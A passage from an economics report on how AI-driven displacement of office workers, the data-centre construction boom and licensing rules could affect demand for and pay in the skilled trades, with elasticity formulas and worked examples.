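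Jysmä, Harju and colleagues (2025) again found a negligible effect in *Do tax credits for cleaning services increase consumption?*, the peer-reviewed version of the cleaning study. They suggest two reasons besides low elasticity: few people may buy cleaning at all, and consumers know little about the rules.

Many people have misunderstood those rules. Harju and colleagues surveyed 800 Finns aged 25 to 65 in April 2020 and asked how much credit the €4,000 bathroom would earn at a rate of 40%. The right answer was €300, because the first €100 doesn't count. The median answer was €400 and the average was €593. Tax records show that thousands of people made a costlier mistake between 2009 and 2011. They claimed for exactly €3,000 of labour, apparently because €3,000 was the maximum credit, but they needed almost €5,200 of labour costs to get that much.

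People can't respond to a discount they don't know about, so the cleaning result probably understates how much they would respond to a lower quote from a plumber. In July 2009, Sweden made the discount much more visible by having firms take it off the bill. Swedish cleaning firms' sales then rose by 4% to 11% compared with Finnish firms'. Customers may have been reacting to the lower price they now saw, but the researchers put little weight on this comparison because the recession was hitting Finland harder, Finland had just changed its own credit, and cleaning prices had risen faster in Sweden.

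Renovation is much closer to the trades than cleaning is, but the evidence on it is weaker. In January 2009, Finland raised the maximum renovation credit from €1,150 to €3,000. Harju and colleagues compared renovation firms with car dealers, garages and logistics firms of similar size and recent growth. The renovation firms' sales fell by about 9% relative to the others. A bigger subsidy is very unlikely to have made people renovate less. The recession probably hit renovation harder than the comparison firms, which could easily have hidden a rise of several per cent caused by the credit.

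The reform also left the price of small jobs unchanged, because the credit stayed at 60% of labour costs and a customer reached the old maximum only at about €2,080 of labour. Even in a normal year, data from the reform would have shown only how people respond to cheaper large jobs.

A rough estimate also comes from the survey, in which Harju and colleagues asked people how they would react if the credit fell from 50% to 40% of labour costs. Of those who answered, 626 said it would not affect their willingness to buy and 160 said it would. Among people who had recently bought services, the answers imply that purchases would fall by about 4%. The change would raise the price of labour after the credit by 20%, so the elasticity with respect to that price is about 0.2. If labour is half of the bill before the credit, though, the total the customer pays rises by less than 7%, and η is about 0.6.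 The question was hypothetical, but the answers make the η of 0.5 in the worked example look reasonable.

### Evidence of a larger response

Customers respond more clearly to a discount when they can choose when to buy and the discount is about to end. Germany cut VAT by three percentage points for the second half of 2020. Bachmann, Born and colleagues (2026) found in *A Temporary VAT Cut as Unconventional Fiscal Policy* that people who thought shops had passed on the cut spent more on durable goods than people who didn't. Spending on things that wear out sooner, such as clothes, rose less. A new kitchen is also durable, so owners might well hurry to order one during a sale, but a lasting fall in carpenters' pay gives them no deadline.

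Sweden temporarily made trade work cheaper to support builders through a slump. From 12 May to the end of 2025, it raised the tax deduction for repairs and renovation from 30% to 50% of labour costs. In a government example, this cut the customer's bill by 21%, from 3,800 to 3,000 kronor. Most plausible wage cuts would lower bills by less, and about 1.1 million people had used the deduction in 2023, so a strong response should have been visible.

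Swedish agencies disagreed in advance about how strong the effect of temporarily raising the renovation subsidy would be. IFAU, a labour-market research institute, supported the change in *Tillfälligt höjd subventionsgrad för rotavdraget* and thought it could increase demand while many building workers were unemployed. Ekonomistyrningsverket, the state's financial management authority, opposed it in *Yttrande över promemorian Tillfälligt höjd subventionsgrad för rotavdraget* (2025) because it expected the effects on employment to be small or diminishing relative to the cost. The ministry expected more renovation, partly because people would bring planned jobs forward. It thought the effect on employment was hard to judge and expected none in the long run.

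The discount even gave some customers a reason to delay part of their work. The maximum deduction stayed at 50,000 kronor, which a customer would now reach with 100,000 kronor of labour instead of about 167,000. *Remissvar* (2025), from Sweden's National Institute of Economic Research (Konjunkturinstitutet), warned that people planning larger jobs might therefore do part of the work in 2025 and the rest in 2026.

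Builders' merchants saw no clear effect in May but some signs of more activity in June, according to Fastighetstidningen, a Swedish property magazine. The Finnish Commerce Federation's *The increase in the tax credit for household expenses will speed up* claims that the change quickly increased the number of renovations in Sweden. This is weak evidence, because the federation gives no figures, represents hardware and interior design shops, and was arguing for a similar measure in Finland.

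Finland has raised its own credit from 35% to 40% of a firm's labour charge, and the maximum from €1,600 to €2,100, according to *Hushållsavdraget höjs retroaktivt* (2026), an October announcement by the tax administration, Skatteförvaltningen. The change covers 2026 and 2027, including work people had already paid for since January. It lowers the after-credit price of labour by less than 8%, or the whole bill by about 3% if labour is half of it. Researchers would struggle to detect the response to such a small change. In Taloustaito's *Kysely*, a survey published by the Finnish taxpayers' association, nearly half of respondents said they would buy more eligible services if the credit rose. But such answers depend heavily on the question. In the 2020 survey, about half of respondents said that cutting the maximum credit from €2,250 to €1,000 would affect their willingness to buy, while only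 a fifth said so about cutting the rate from 50% to 40% of labour costs.

Housing studies generally find that people buy moderately more housing when it gets cheaper. In the 1970s, the US government ran an experiment that paid low-income renters a fixed share of their rent. Eric Hanushek and John Quigley (1980) used it to estimate a price elasticity of 0.64 in Pittsburgh and 0.45 in Phoenix. These renters mostly moved to better existing homes, so the estimates measure demand for housing and are little help in predicting how quickly builders can supply it. Joseph Gyourko and Albert Saiz (2004) found that American owners spend much less on renovation when a house is worth less than it would cost to build. Cheaper builders could make it worthwhile for those owners to go ahead with work they had postponed.

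Demand for energy retrofits, such as insulation and new heating, has responded very strongly to lower prices in some cases and very weakly in others. From 2020, Italy offered owners a tax credit worth 110% of the cost, which they could pass on to a bank or contractor. Owners renovated roughly half a million buildings, and the credit cost the state more than €120 billion. Meredith Fowlie, Michael Greenstone and Catherine Wolfram (2015) studied a programme in Michigan that offered poorer households about $5,000 of such work. Only about 6% of the households took part, even after an expensive campaign of visits and phone calls. The paperwork and disruption seem to have put people off even though the work was free.

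Italy's boom is a poor guide to what lower wages would do. If wages were half the cost of a retrofit, even free labor would only halve the bill. Customers who responded strongly to free renovations might barely respond to a 10% discount.

### How elastic each kind of work is

The table applies the Hicks-Marshall formula to each kind of work. The labour shares and values of η are judgements based on the evidence above, and σ is 0.4 throughout.

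| Work | Labour's share of cost | Likely η | Resulting ε_D | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency repair | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.19 | Fairly sure, though from reasoning more than tests |
| Routine maintenance | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.33 | Moderately sure; home cleaning is the nearest good test |
| Renovation | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.45 to 0.95 | Unsure; the best direct test coincided with a recession |
| New building | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.43 to 0.58 | Unsure; depends on local land and permits |
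| Industrial work | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | Unsure; very little direct evidence |

Demand for workers is inelastic in every row, so a 10% cut in pay would create fewer than 10% more jobs. Large errors in the numbers wouldn't change that conclusion for repairs. If η for emergency repair were five times as high as in the table, ε_D would still be only 0.47. The conclusion could most easily be wrong for renovation, where an η of 2 would raise ε_D to 1.2. Lower prices may therefore bring a good deal of new work to a carpenter who fits kitchens, but they won't for a plumber who mostly fixes leaks.

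In new building and industrial work, most of the response comes from σ. Builders who can choose between a site crew and factory-made wall panels will keep more of the crew if its wages fall. Better robots would give them more such choices. If σ rose to 1 in new building and η were 0.75, ε_D would be about 0.93, roughly double its present value. Builders would then hire many more people when wages fell, but also replace many more with robots when robots got cheaper.

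## What shifts demand for trade work

Demand for trade work shifts when people would buy more or less of it at every price. For example, a raise may lead a homeowner to order a second bathroom at the price plumbers already charge, whereas an order she places only because plumbers have cut their prices is not a shift in demand. The difference matters to displaced office workers because a rise in demand can create jobs at today's pay, while lower prices create jobs only after pay has fallen.

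*Data center construction is draining homebuilders' skilled workforce* (Once, 2026) reports that American new-home sales rose 14.2% in October 2026 as builders cut prices and offered incentives, yet builders' confidence fell in November to its lowest level since 2012. Buyers responded to the discounts, but demand at full price was weak.

In the hypothetical town, customers want 100 plumbers at $40 an hour, and 30 newcomers push the wage down to $30. If a company starts building a data centre nearby and demand rises to 130 plumbers at $40, all 30 newcomers find work and the wage stays at $40. If laid-off office workers instead cancel enough bathroom projects to cut demand to 85 plumbers at $40, the 30 newcomers push the wage down to $25.

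### How many jobs data centres provide

Official figures cover spending on data centre construction but not the number of people employed in it. In mid-2025 that spending was about $40 billion a year, excluding the computers. Estimates of its growth since then differ. NAHB's *Data Center Boom Helps Offset Softer Construction Hiring* (2026) gives 46% over a year, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Construction Rises 73.2% as Other Private Construction Falls* (2026) gives 73.2% for the year to August. Growth at these rates from $40 billion would put annual spending at $58 billion to $69 billion.

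Associated Builders and Contractors assumes about 3,450 construction jobs for each $1 billion of spending. At that ratio, data centre construction provides 200,000 to 240,000 jobs. If 59% of these are trade jobs, as in construction generally, it employs 120,000 to 140,000 tradespeople, or about 1% of all American trade workers. CSIS expects data centres to need another 140,000 tradespeople by 2030, which would roughly double the current number.

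The ratio gives only a rough estimate. EconoTimes reports that other private construction fell by about $88 billion over the same year. By that ratio, the fall should have eliminated about 300,000 jobs, at least three times as many as the growth in data centres added, but construction employment rose by 124,000 in the year to October. Growth in highway building may explain part of the difference, and contractors may have kept staff on through a lull. So the estimate for data centres could easily be wrong by half in either direction.

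Few of these jobs outlast construction. Virginia's legislative audit commission found in 2024 that a typical data centre there had about 1,500 workers on site at the peak of construction and needed about 50 once it opened, including guards and computer technicians.

The number of construction jobs therefore depends on how fast companies build data centres, not on how many exist. Suppose a region builds two data centres every year, and each employs 1,500 construction workers for that year. After ten years, the region has 3,000 construction workers and 1,000 permanent staff. If building stops, only the construction workers lose their jobs. If building continues at the same pace, they stay employed, but there are no additional construction jobs for newcomers.

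Some forecasts show the pace rising sharply. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts American AI investment at $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. Computing equipment accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of a typical AI campus, and buildings and power supply account for the rest. If the same split holds for the whole sum, about $430 billion a year would go to buildings and power. At 3,450 jobs per $1 billion, that spending would employ about 1.5 million people.

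That figure is an upper limit, because much of the money would buy land, turbines and transformers. But even a third of it would be 500,000 jobs, enough for about three-quarters of the 652,000 newcomers who would arrive if AI displaced 5% of knowledge workers and a quarter of them turned to the trades. This is the strongest evidence for Jensen Huang's view that the build-out needs a huge number of tradespeople. The build-out depends on companies finding the money, the electricity and enough customers for the computing. Van Nieuwerburgh warns investors about delays, equipment that becomes obsolete and uncertainty over what the sites will later be worth.

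### What the boom does to the rest of the economy

American companies now spend about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment in them, or roughly 2.5% of GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to measure the effect of the increase in this spending. He estimated that by the third quarter of 2026 it had raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points, or 170,000 people.

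The effect is small mainly because companies import most of the equipment, and spending on foreign chips doesn't employ American workers. Furman assumes that about 90% of the computers come from abroad but only about 10% of the construction, so tradespeople gain more from each dollar of construction spending than the GDP figure suggests. When he adds the stock-market boom that came with the build-out, the combined effect doubles to 0.6% of GDP and unemployment falls by 0.3 percentage points. He stresses that these estimates come from one model and are not definitive.

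Some of electricians' gains come at the expense of other tradespeople. In Furman's simulation, the extra demand leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, and higher rates discourage people from building and buying homes. Data centres also compete with homebuilders for workers. In an analysis reported by Once, the consultancy Oxford Economics compared the ten states that spend most on data centres with the rest of the country. Among electrical, plumbing and HVAC contractors in the typical top-ten state, employment on nonresidential work has outgrown employment on housing by 17.7% since late 2021, compared with 4.6% elsewhere. If those ten states had followed the national pattern, up to 45,000 more people would be building homes.

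Pay seems to be part of the attraction. In states with a data-centre boom, pay for skilled tradespeople is rising faster than pay in homebuilding, according to *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Oxford Economics found that commercial building wages had risen more relative to industrial building wages in the ten states than elsewhere, but called the difference "suggestive rather than statistically conclusive".

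An electrician who moves from a housing site to a data centre leaves a vacancy only if the homebuilder still wants to build, and in late 2026 many don't. Data centres are therefore employing people who might otherwise have been laid off, but opening few places for anyone else. If mortgage rates fall and housing recovers while the data-centre boom continues, both kinds of employer will want electricians at once. Oxford Economics estimates that the country is short of about 3 million homes, so the demand could be large, and people who had just finished an apprenticeship would then have very good job prospects.

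### Power lines, factories and everything else

Spending on power construction, including oil and gas, rose 6% in the year before Furman wrote, after adjusting for construction costs. He thinks some of it probably serves data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the build-out to need roughly as much new electricity as all American homes use. Work on the grid may outlast the data-centre boom, because power companies have to maintain lines and substations for decades. But a line built for a data centre that never opens would need much less work.

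Factory construction provides less work than it used to. Spending on it fell 22% over the same year, and *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (Obando, 2026) describes a further fall. Yet manufacturers have added 117,000 jobs since December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Some of those jobs may be at recently completed plants. Running a factory takes fewer electricians and mechanics than building it, but they are needed for as long as it operates.

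Most other building is shrinking. Furman reports that nonresidential construction other than data centres and power fell 13% in a year. Office and warehouse construction also fell 13% each. The declines aren't new. *Construction spending dropped 3.2% in June* (Phillips, 2026) reports that private nonresidential spending outside data centres fell 7.9% over the year to June. *Construction Spending Declines In July From June And A Year Earlier* (Associated General Contractors of America, 2026) reports soft demand for most types of project and growth mainly in data centres, power and highways.

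Employment is moving in the same directions. In October, nonresidential construction added 13,300 jobs while construction as a whole lost 3,000, according to Contractor, so residential construction must have lost about 16,300. One month's figures can be misleading, but these fit the pattern of the past year.

### If thinking becomes cheap and physical work stays scarce

A more hopeful argument is that AI could raise demand for trade work even if nobody built another data centre. If AI did office work for almost nothing, designs, contracts and programs would be plentiful, and work that still needed people on site would limit output. A developer who paid almost nothing for architectural and legal work could plan twice as many flats but would still need electricians to wire each one. Electricians would become the bottleneck, and customers would bid up their pay.

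The research group Epoch AI has estimated that automating all work that people can do remotely would raise economic output two- to tenfold. A simple model shows how an estimate could span such a wide range. Suppose that remote tasks account for a third of the economy and physical tasks for two-thirds. Let *e* measure how easily the economy can use more remote work in place of physical work, with 0 meaning not at all. If AI makes remote work free and unlimited, and *e* is below 1, then:

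output is multiplied by 1.5 to the power of *e* / (1 − *e*)

The 1.5 is 1 divided by the two-thirds share of physical tasks. Output rises by half if *e* is 0.5, doubles if *e* is about 0.63, and rises tenfold if *e* is 0.85. Nobody knows the right value, because no economy has yet had nearly free remote work.

In this model, physical workers receive all the income because their labour is the only scarce thing left. In a real economy, the owners of land, energy, chips and machines would take a share, perhaps a very large one. A shortage of plots and permits would still limit building. The argument fails once robots can do the physical work cheaply.

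People often support the argument with Baumol's cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen developed in the 1960s. Playing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did 200 years ago, yet musicians earn far more. As other workers became more productive and better paid, orchestras had to raise pay or lose their players. Similarly, a plumber probably doesn't fix many more leaks in a day than one did in 1980, but his pay has had to keep up with what he could earn elsewhere.

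That mechanism depends on other employers competing for workers who could otherwise be plumbers. If AI makes accountants more productive and their firms hire more of them at higher pay, contractors will have to pay more to keep people in plumbing. If AI replaces the accountants, plumbers have fewer attractive jobs to leave for, so contractors have less reason to raise pay. Trade pay can still rise in that case, but only if someone has more money and spends it on trade work.

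Demand for trade work therefore depends heavily on who receives the income from AI. Suppose office workers lose $100 billion a year in pay and would have spent 3% of it on trade work, while shareholders of AI companies spend only 1% of any extra income that way. Tradespeople would lose $3 billion a year in orders. AI would increase total demand for trade work only if shareholders gained more than $300 billion a year, three times what office workers lost.

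Households could gain from AI as well as shareholders. If competition drives down the price of legal advice, accounting and software, every household that keeps its income will have more left to spend. Governments could also tax AI profits and use the money to build schools and railways. But richer people might prefer to spend on restaurant meals, travel or care for their parents, which also need physical work, rather than on trade work. Only about 12% of American employees outside the knowledge occupations are in the trades, so a general shortage of physical workers would also help many people outside the trades.

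The large gain in output hasn't arrived yet. Furman thinks AI is beginning to raise productivity, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". Economists at the Federal Reserve attribute the recent pickup in American productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). This evidence comes from the technology's early years, so it is little help in predicting what would happen if AI took over all remote work.

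### Customers who lose their pay

Displaced office workers also used to hire tradespeople. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, provide a simple formula for how much spending a group of businesses loses when AI displaces one worker:

lost spending = λ × (1 − *r*) × *w*

Here *w* is the worker's pay, λ is the share of income she spends with those businesses, and *r* is the share of her lost pay that she recovers through a new job, benefits or other sources. (The paper's own symbol for *r* is η, the letter that economists also use for the price elasticity of demand.)

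The $90,000 payroll manager whose next best job pays $67,500 has an *r* of 0.75. American homeowners spend about $500 billion a year on improvements and repairs, or 2% to 3% of all households' after-tax income. A λ of 3% is therefore a fairly high estimate for the trades. The formula then gives 0.03 × 0.25 × $90,000, or $675 a year.

Across the economy, this adds up to a small loss of work. If AI displaced 5% of knowledge workers, or 2.6 million people, and all of them were like the payroll manager, tradespeople would lose about $1.8 billion of orders. At 3,450 jobs per $1 billion, that is about 6,000 jobs. The loss could be larger, because people who lose their jobs usually cut optional spending by more than their income falls. But even if they cancelled all of their trade work, including repairs, the loss would be $7 billion and 24,000 jobs. If a quarter of the displaced workers sought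 trade work, there would be 27 newcomers for each of those 24,000 jobs.

Most of the immediate pressure on tradespeople would come from displaced office workers entering the trades, though critics of the advice to learn a trade are right that office workers are also customers. Their lost spending would matter as much only if people who kept their jobs also spent less on trade work, which could happen in several ways.

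- **Fear.** An analyst who expects to be next will not order a new kitchen. If the other 49.5 million knowledge workers cut their trade spending by a fifth, tradespeople would lose another $27 billion of orders and about 92,000 jobs.
- **Moving house.** People often renovate just before they sell a home or just after they buy one. Someone who isn't sure of her salary puts off both the move and the work, and a bank may refuse her a mortgage.
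- **Offices.** If each of the 2.6 million displaced workers had 150 square feet of office, and employers refitted it every ten years at $150 a square foot, contractors would lose about $6 billion a year and 20,000 jobs. Turning empty offices into flats would replace some of that work.
- **Public budgets.** Governments that collect less income tax may postpone roads and schools. Highways are among the few kinds of construction that grew in mid-2026.

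Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mainly ask why employers would keep cutting jobs when this hurts their own sales. In one of their illustrations, AI costs 30% as much as a worker, workers spend half their income with the firms in the model, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income (*r* = 0.3). A firm that automates a $90,000 job saves $63,000 a year, before the cost of fitting AI into its operations. The worker then spends $31,500 less, but this loss is spread across all the firms, so a firm with hundreds of competitors bears little of it.

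Each further job is harder to automate, so the firm continues until integrating AI for one more job would cost the full $63,000. If the firms could agree to maximise their joint profits, they would also count the lost sales and stop when that cost reached $31,500. Because integration costs rise steadily in the model, competing firms automate twice as many jobs as they would if they cooperated. Retraining that raises *r* reduces this excess automation, but within the model only a tax on automation eliminates it.

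If a law firm replaces its clerks with AI and they stop ordering bathrooms, plumbers lose work. The firm loses none of its own sales, so it has no reason to take the plumbers' losses into account, even if it is the only law firm in town.

The model produces the opposite result if *r* is above 1. Displaced workers then earn and spend more than before, and firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that data centres and energy projects could bring this about, but note that workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses. The value of *r* depends partly on the trades, because a clerk who becomes a well-paid electrician spends more than she used to, while an accountant who can't find an apprenticeship may have to stop spending altogether.

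The paper is theoretical and doesn't show that firms have automated too much. Its basic version assumes that wages stay fixed and that owners spend none of their profits with the firms in the model. Relaxing these assumptions shrinks or delays the problem but doesn't remove it. So far, there is little lost income to measure. Carollo and colleagues describe AI's effects on the American labour market as small and somewhat mixed, though they expect most of the transition to come later.

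### How far trade work fell after 2006

Demand for trade work can fall much further when a downturn spreads, as it did in the American housing crash. Builders started more than 2 million homes in 2005 and only about 550,000 in 2009. Construction employment fell 30%, from a peak of 7.7 million in April 2006 to 5.4 million by early 2011. Total employment fell by about 6% in the recession.

Homebuilding lost the most jobs. Employment at residential builders and their subcontractors fell by more than 40%, from about 3.4 million to 2.0 million. The rest of construction lost about a fifth of its jobs, because companies and local governments also stopped building once the recession reached them. The number of electricians fell from about 630,000 in 2008 to 510,000 in 2011, according to the official survey of employers. Construction employment as a whole did not return to its 2006 peak until 2022.

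Lost wages were only a small part of the cause. Builders had put up too many houses, banks had lent too much against them, and prices collapsed. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi (2014) found that American counties where households lost more housing wealth also lost more jobs in shops, restaurants and other businesses that served local customers. Even people who kept their salaries felt poorer and could no longer borrow against their homes.

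Mass displacement of office workers could start a similar chain of events if many of them had to sell houses in the same expensive cities. But the United States now has too few homes, and builders start far fewer homes than they did in 2005, so homebuilding has less room to fall. Repeating the 30% loss would probably take a financial crisis as well as job losses from AI, though a fall of 5% or 10% would take much less.

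### A boom and a slump at the same time

Suppose the hypothetical town's 100 plumbers divide their work as shown in the table below. Then a company more than doubles its hiring for a local data centre, while some of the town's office workers lose their jobs to AI. The table shows how many plumbers customers want at $40 an hour.

| Work | Now | Boom, few office jobs lost | Boom, many office jobs lost | Many jobs lost, data centre finished |
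|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 60 | 58 | 48 | 48 |
| Shops, offices and public buildings | 30 | 30 | 26 | 26 |
| Data centre | 10 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 113 | 99 | 75 |

The data centre hires 15 more plumbers in both boom columns. If households lose little income, customers want 13 more plumbers in total, and nearly half of the 30 newcomers can find work at today's pay. If home work falls by a fifth and work on shops, offices and public buildings drops from 30 plumbers to 26, the whole gain disappears. Once the data centre opens, customers want only 75 plumbers at $40, even before counting the newcomers.

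The result depends on the initial size of each kind of work as well as how fast it grows or shrinks. Six times as many of the town's plumbers work on homes as on the data centre, so a 1% fall in home work cancels a 6% rise in data-centre work. The imbalance is greater nationally. Roughly 2 million American tradespeople work on housing, about 15 times as many as build data centres. A 7% fall in housing work would cancel all 140,000 extra jobs that CSIS expects from data centres by 2030, and residential employment fell by about 42% after 2006.

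In the same example, the optimists could be right if AI made most of the town's households richer. If households ordered a quarter more plumbing work, they would need 75 plumbers instead of 60. With the data centre still under construction and other work unchanged, customers would want 130 plumbers in total, enough to employ all 30 newcomers at $40 an hour. A modest rise in household spending would create as much work for the trades as a large boom in data centres, and that work wouldn't end when a building was finished.

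The total also hides which trades gain, because a data centre needs electricians, pipefitters and HVAC technicians but few carpenters or roofers.

AI drives both the data-centre boom and the loss of office jobs. If AI disappoints, companies will probably stop building data centres, but most office workers will keep their jobs and won't need a trade. If it succeeds, data-centre work is likely to be plentiful in the years when many office jobs disappear, which gives displaced workers some protection. That protection lasts only until companies have built enough capacity, and office jobs could go on disappearing for years afterwards.

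Opinions differ on how soon the boom will end. Greg Friedman, chief executive of the property investor Peachtree Group, told Once's magazine that he sees a bubble forming, with about a third of new commercial property investment going into data centres. Oxford Economics considers a slowdown unlikely. In Furman's simulation, ending the build-out and losing the related stock-market gains would cut economic growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, far short of a recession.

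A slowdown that is mild nationally could still be severe for electricians in Virginia or Texas. Oxford Economics expects the ten leading data-centre states to suffer first. It also warns that homebuilding would recover slowly because workers who had left it would take time to return. Apprentices who had trained only on data centres might need some retraining before they could rewire an old house.

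## What new entrants do to pay in the trades

When customers want fewer plumbers, plumbers' pay falls even if nobody new joins the trade. Newcomers push it down further, and how far it falls depends on how customers and existing tradespeople respond. In the hypothetical town, 30 newcomers for every 100 plumbers cut pay by a quarter. The same reasoning gives a formula for any trade and any inflow of workers.

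### How far pay falls

Suppose newcomers equal to *x*% of a trade's workforce arrive and will work for any wage the trade is likely to pay. Let *W* be the percentage change in the wage and *N* the percentage change in the number of people employed.

1. Employers want more workers as the wage falls, so *N* = −ε_D × *W*.
2. Newcomers add *x*% to the number of people willing to work, but a lower wage drives some existing tradespeople out. The number willing therefore changes by *x* + ε_S × *W*, where *W* is negative.
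3. The wage stops falling when the two changes are equal, so −ε_D × *W* = *x* + ε_S × *W*.

Solving for *W*, and then for *N*, gives:

*W* = −*x* / (ε_D + ε_S)

*N* = *x* × ε_D / (ε_D + ε_S)

Suppose the inflow is 10% and ε_D is 0.45, the figure for a contractor whose costs are half labour and whose customers respond weakly to price. If no existing tradespeople leave (ε_S = 0), pay falls by about 22%, or nearly $14,000 a year for an electrician earning the median of $62,000. If ε_S is 0.5, pay falls by about 10.5%, or $6,500, and the trade has 4.7% more jobs. In the second case, a trade of 1,000 people would gain 100 newcomers and lose about 53 existing workers.

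These results are approximations, and they become less accurate as the changes get larger. If the elasticities stay constant at every wage, the 22% fall becomes 19% and the 10.5% fall becomes 10%. The formula also counts a newcomer as equal to an experienced worker. Ten apprentices do less work than ten qualified electricians, so the apprentices' effect on pay is smaller at first and grows as they learn.

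The table shows how pay changes after a 10% inflow if the elasticities are different.

| Labour demand elasticity (ε_D) | ε_S = 0 | ε_S = 0.5 | ε_S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (emergency repair) | −53% | −14.5% | −8.4% |
| 0.45 (the example above) | −22% | −10.5% | −6.9% |
| 0.95 (renovation, high estimate) | −10.5% | −6.9% | −5.1% |

The 53% figure is too large for the approximation to be accurate, and assuming constant elasticities would make it 39%. Departures matter most in emergency repair, where lower prices lead to hardly any extra jobs. Pay holds up better only because existing plumbers leave the trade, which is a poor result if the aim is to absorb people.

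ε_S is probably low in the first year or two, since a plumber of 50 with a van and a list of customers won't quit over a 5% pay cut. It rises over a decade as school-leavers choose other work. But AI may also shrink the office jobs that many tradespeople leave for, so mass displacement could lower ε_S just as it raises *x*, and pay would fall further for both reasons.

A simultaneous rise in demand offsets the inflow. If customers want *d*% more workers at the current wage, the formula becomes:

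*W* = (*d* − *x*) / (ε_D + ε_S)

When *d* equals *x*, pay doesn't change, whatever the elasticities are, and every newcomer finds a job. A 5% rise in demand would halve the fall in pay in the example to 5.3%. A 5% drop, perhaps because worried office workers had cancelled kitchen renovations, would increase it to 15.8%. Across all American trades, a 10% rise in demand means about 1.25 million jobs, roughly nine times the 140,000 that CSIS expects data centres to add by 2030. These jobs would also have to be in addition to any new ones that the usual school-leavers and immigrants will fill.

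Under the formula, with ε_D at 0.45 and ε_S at 0.5, trade pay falls by about 2% if AI displaces 5% of knowledge workers and a tenth of them seek trade work. If a quarter do, pay falls by 5.5%, or by 3.4% if the trades start with a 2% shortage of workers. Which trades the newcomers choose can matter more than how many there are. If the tenth all try to become electricians, plumbers or heating and cooling mechanics, pay in those three trades falls by about 17%.

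### Who loses first

Newcomers to a trade compete first with its helpers, because a former office worker can carry materials, pull cable and clear up in the first year, as helpers do. If 12,000 displaced workers a year tried to become electricians, they would equal only 1.5% of the country's electricians but 18% of its 65,000 electricians' helpers. With the same elasticities, helpers' pay would fall by about 19% if all the newcomers started in those jobs. Experienced electricians might earn more for a few years, because contractors need them to supervise the apprentices.

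Newcomers lose out as well as helpers, though not always through lower pay. A union programme that pays apprentices a fixed share of the qualified rate won't cut that share when more people apply, so its queue gets longer instead. A non-union contractor can offer newcomers less. Employers are usually more reluctant to cut existing workers' pay, but they can freeze it. If prices rise by 3.5% a year, a three-year freeze lowers real pay by about 10%.

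Painters and other workers in unlicensed trades are probably next. Licensed employees have more time, because newcomers can't take their jobs until they qualify.

Self-employed contractors may be the last to lose income, and some who employ others gain at first. Suppose a contractor charges $1,000 for a job and pays $500 of it in wages. If wages fall by 10.5%, the contractor saves about $52 and keeps it until competitors cut their prices, when the saving passes to the customer. A plumber who works alone has no wages to cut, so when the going price drops to $948, he earns about $52 less. Newcomers need experience, tools and customers before they can compete with him, so his earnings are safe for longer than an employee's, but once prices fall he has no employer to delay the cut.

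### How barriers shift the loss to other workers

A licensing requirement can reverse part of this order by leading people to enter other trades. Suppose a town has 100 plumbers and 100 painters, and 20 displaced office workers want to join them. Both trades have an ε_D of 0.45 and an ε_S of 0.5.

| Rule | Plumbers' pay | Painters' pay |
|---|---|---|
| Both trades are open and ten newcomers enter each | −10.5% | −10.5% |
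| Plumbing admits two, and the other 18 take up painting | −2.1% | −19% |

The lower pay then drives out nine or ten painters. If they all seek work as building labourers, of whom the town has 100, labourers' pay falls by about 10% and five labourers leave. With these elasticities, each group that enters an occupation pushes out about half as many people. In practice, the effect should fade faster from one occupation to the next, because people who leave spread out over many large occupations. But the example also ignores that fewer painters want to switch to labouring once it pays less, so painters' pay falls by more than 19%.

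Norwegian workers seem to have gone through such a chain after the oil price collapsed in 2014. Lorentzen (2024) estimated in *Domino Effects* that moves between sectors other than oil made up as much as 42% of the resulting job changes.

Evidence is mixed on whether licences in particular push people into other occupations. The economist Samuel Dodini compared American workers on either side of state borders. Licensed workers earned about 8% more than people in the same occupation in states that didn't require a licence, according to Reason's *Study Finds Occupational Licensing Laws Depress Wages in Other Industries*. But where the share of similarly skilled workers with licences was ten percentage points higher, earnings in all occupations were 1.6% to 2.3% lower, which looks like the painters' loss in the example.

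In a research brief for the Cato Institute (2024), however, Dodini reports no sign that licensing redirects workers into unlicensed jobs. Employment in similar occupations fell rather than rose. A likely explanation is that workers with fewer alternatives have less bargaining power, so employers can pay less and hire fewer people. Licensing plumbers could then hurt painters even if no rejected plumber took up painting. But Dodini studied ordinary licensing rules, not a wave of displaced workers. Immigrants to Norway did go mainly into unlicensed building trades, so it is still reasonable to expect crowding from a large inflow.

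### When AI changes pay everywhere at once

The inflow formula treats pay outside the trade as fixed, but AI would change that pay at the same time. Carpena and Galle (2026) model the whole labour market in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*. They divide American workers into nine broad occupation groups, each of which combines labour with machines, and trace AI's effects across the groups.

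1. AI makes the machines in an exposed occupation more productive, so the work costs less.
2. Employers use more AI and less labour for each unit of work. The substitution elasticity (σ) measures how strongly they do this.
3. Customers buy more of the cheaper work, which creates jobs. The price elasticity of demand (η) measures this response. Carpena and Galle call it ψ.
4. If employers' response is the stronger one, pay in the exposed occupation falls relative to pay elsewhere, and some workers leave. The reallocation elasticity (κ) measures how readily they move.
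5. The people who leave compete for other jobs and hold down pay there. Carpena and Galle call these changes ripple effects.

In a simplified version with the same σ and κ for everyone, these responses combine into one expression:

change in relative pay = (σ − η) / (σ + κ − 1) × change in relative cost

The numerator determines whether workers in the exposed occupation lose or gain relative to others. If σ equals η, the extra orders replace the work that AI takes over, and relative pay stays the same. If η is larger, AI raises relative pay. The denominator determines how unequal the results are. When people move easily, κ is large, and a fall in demand for clerks causes a small loss for many workers instead of a large loss for clerks.

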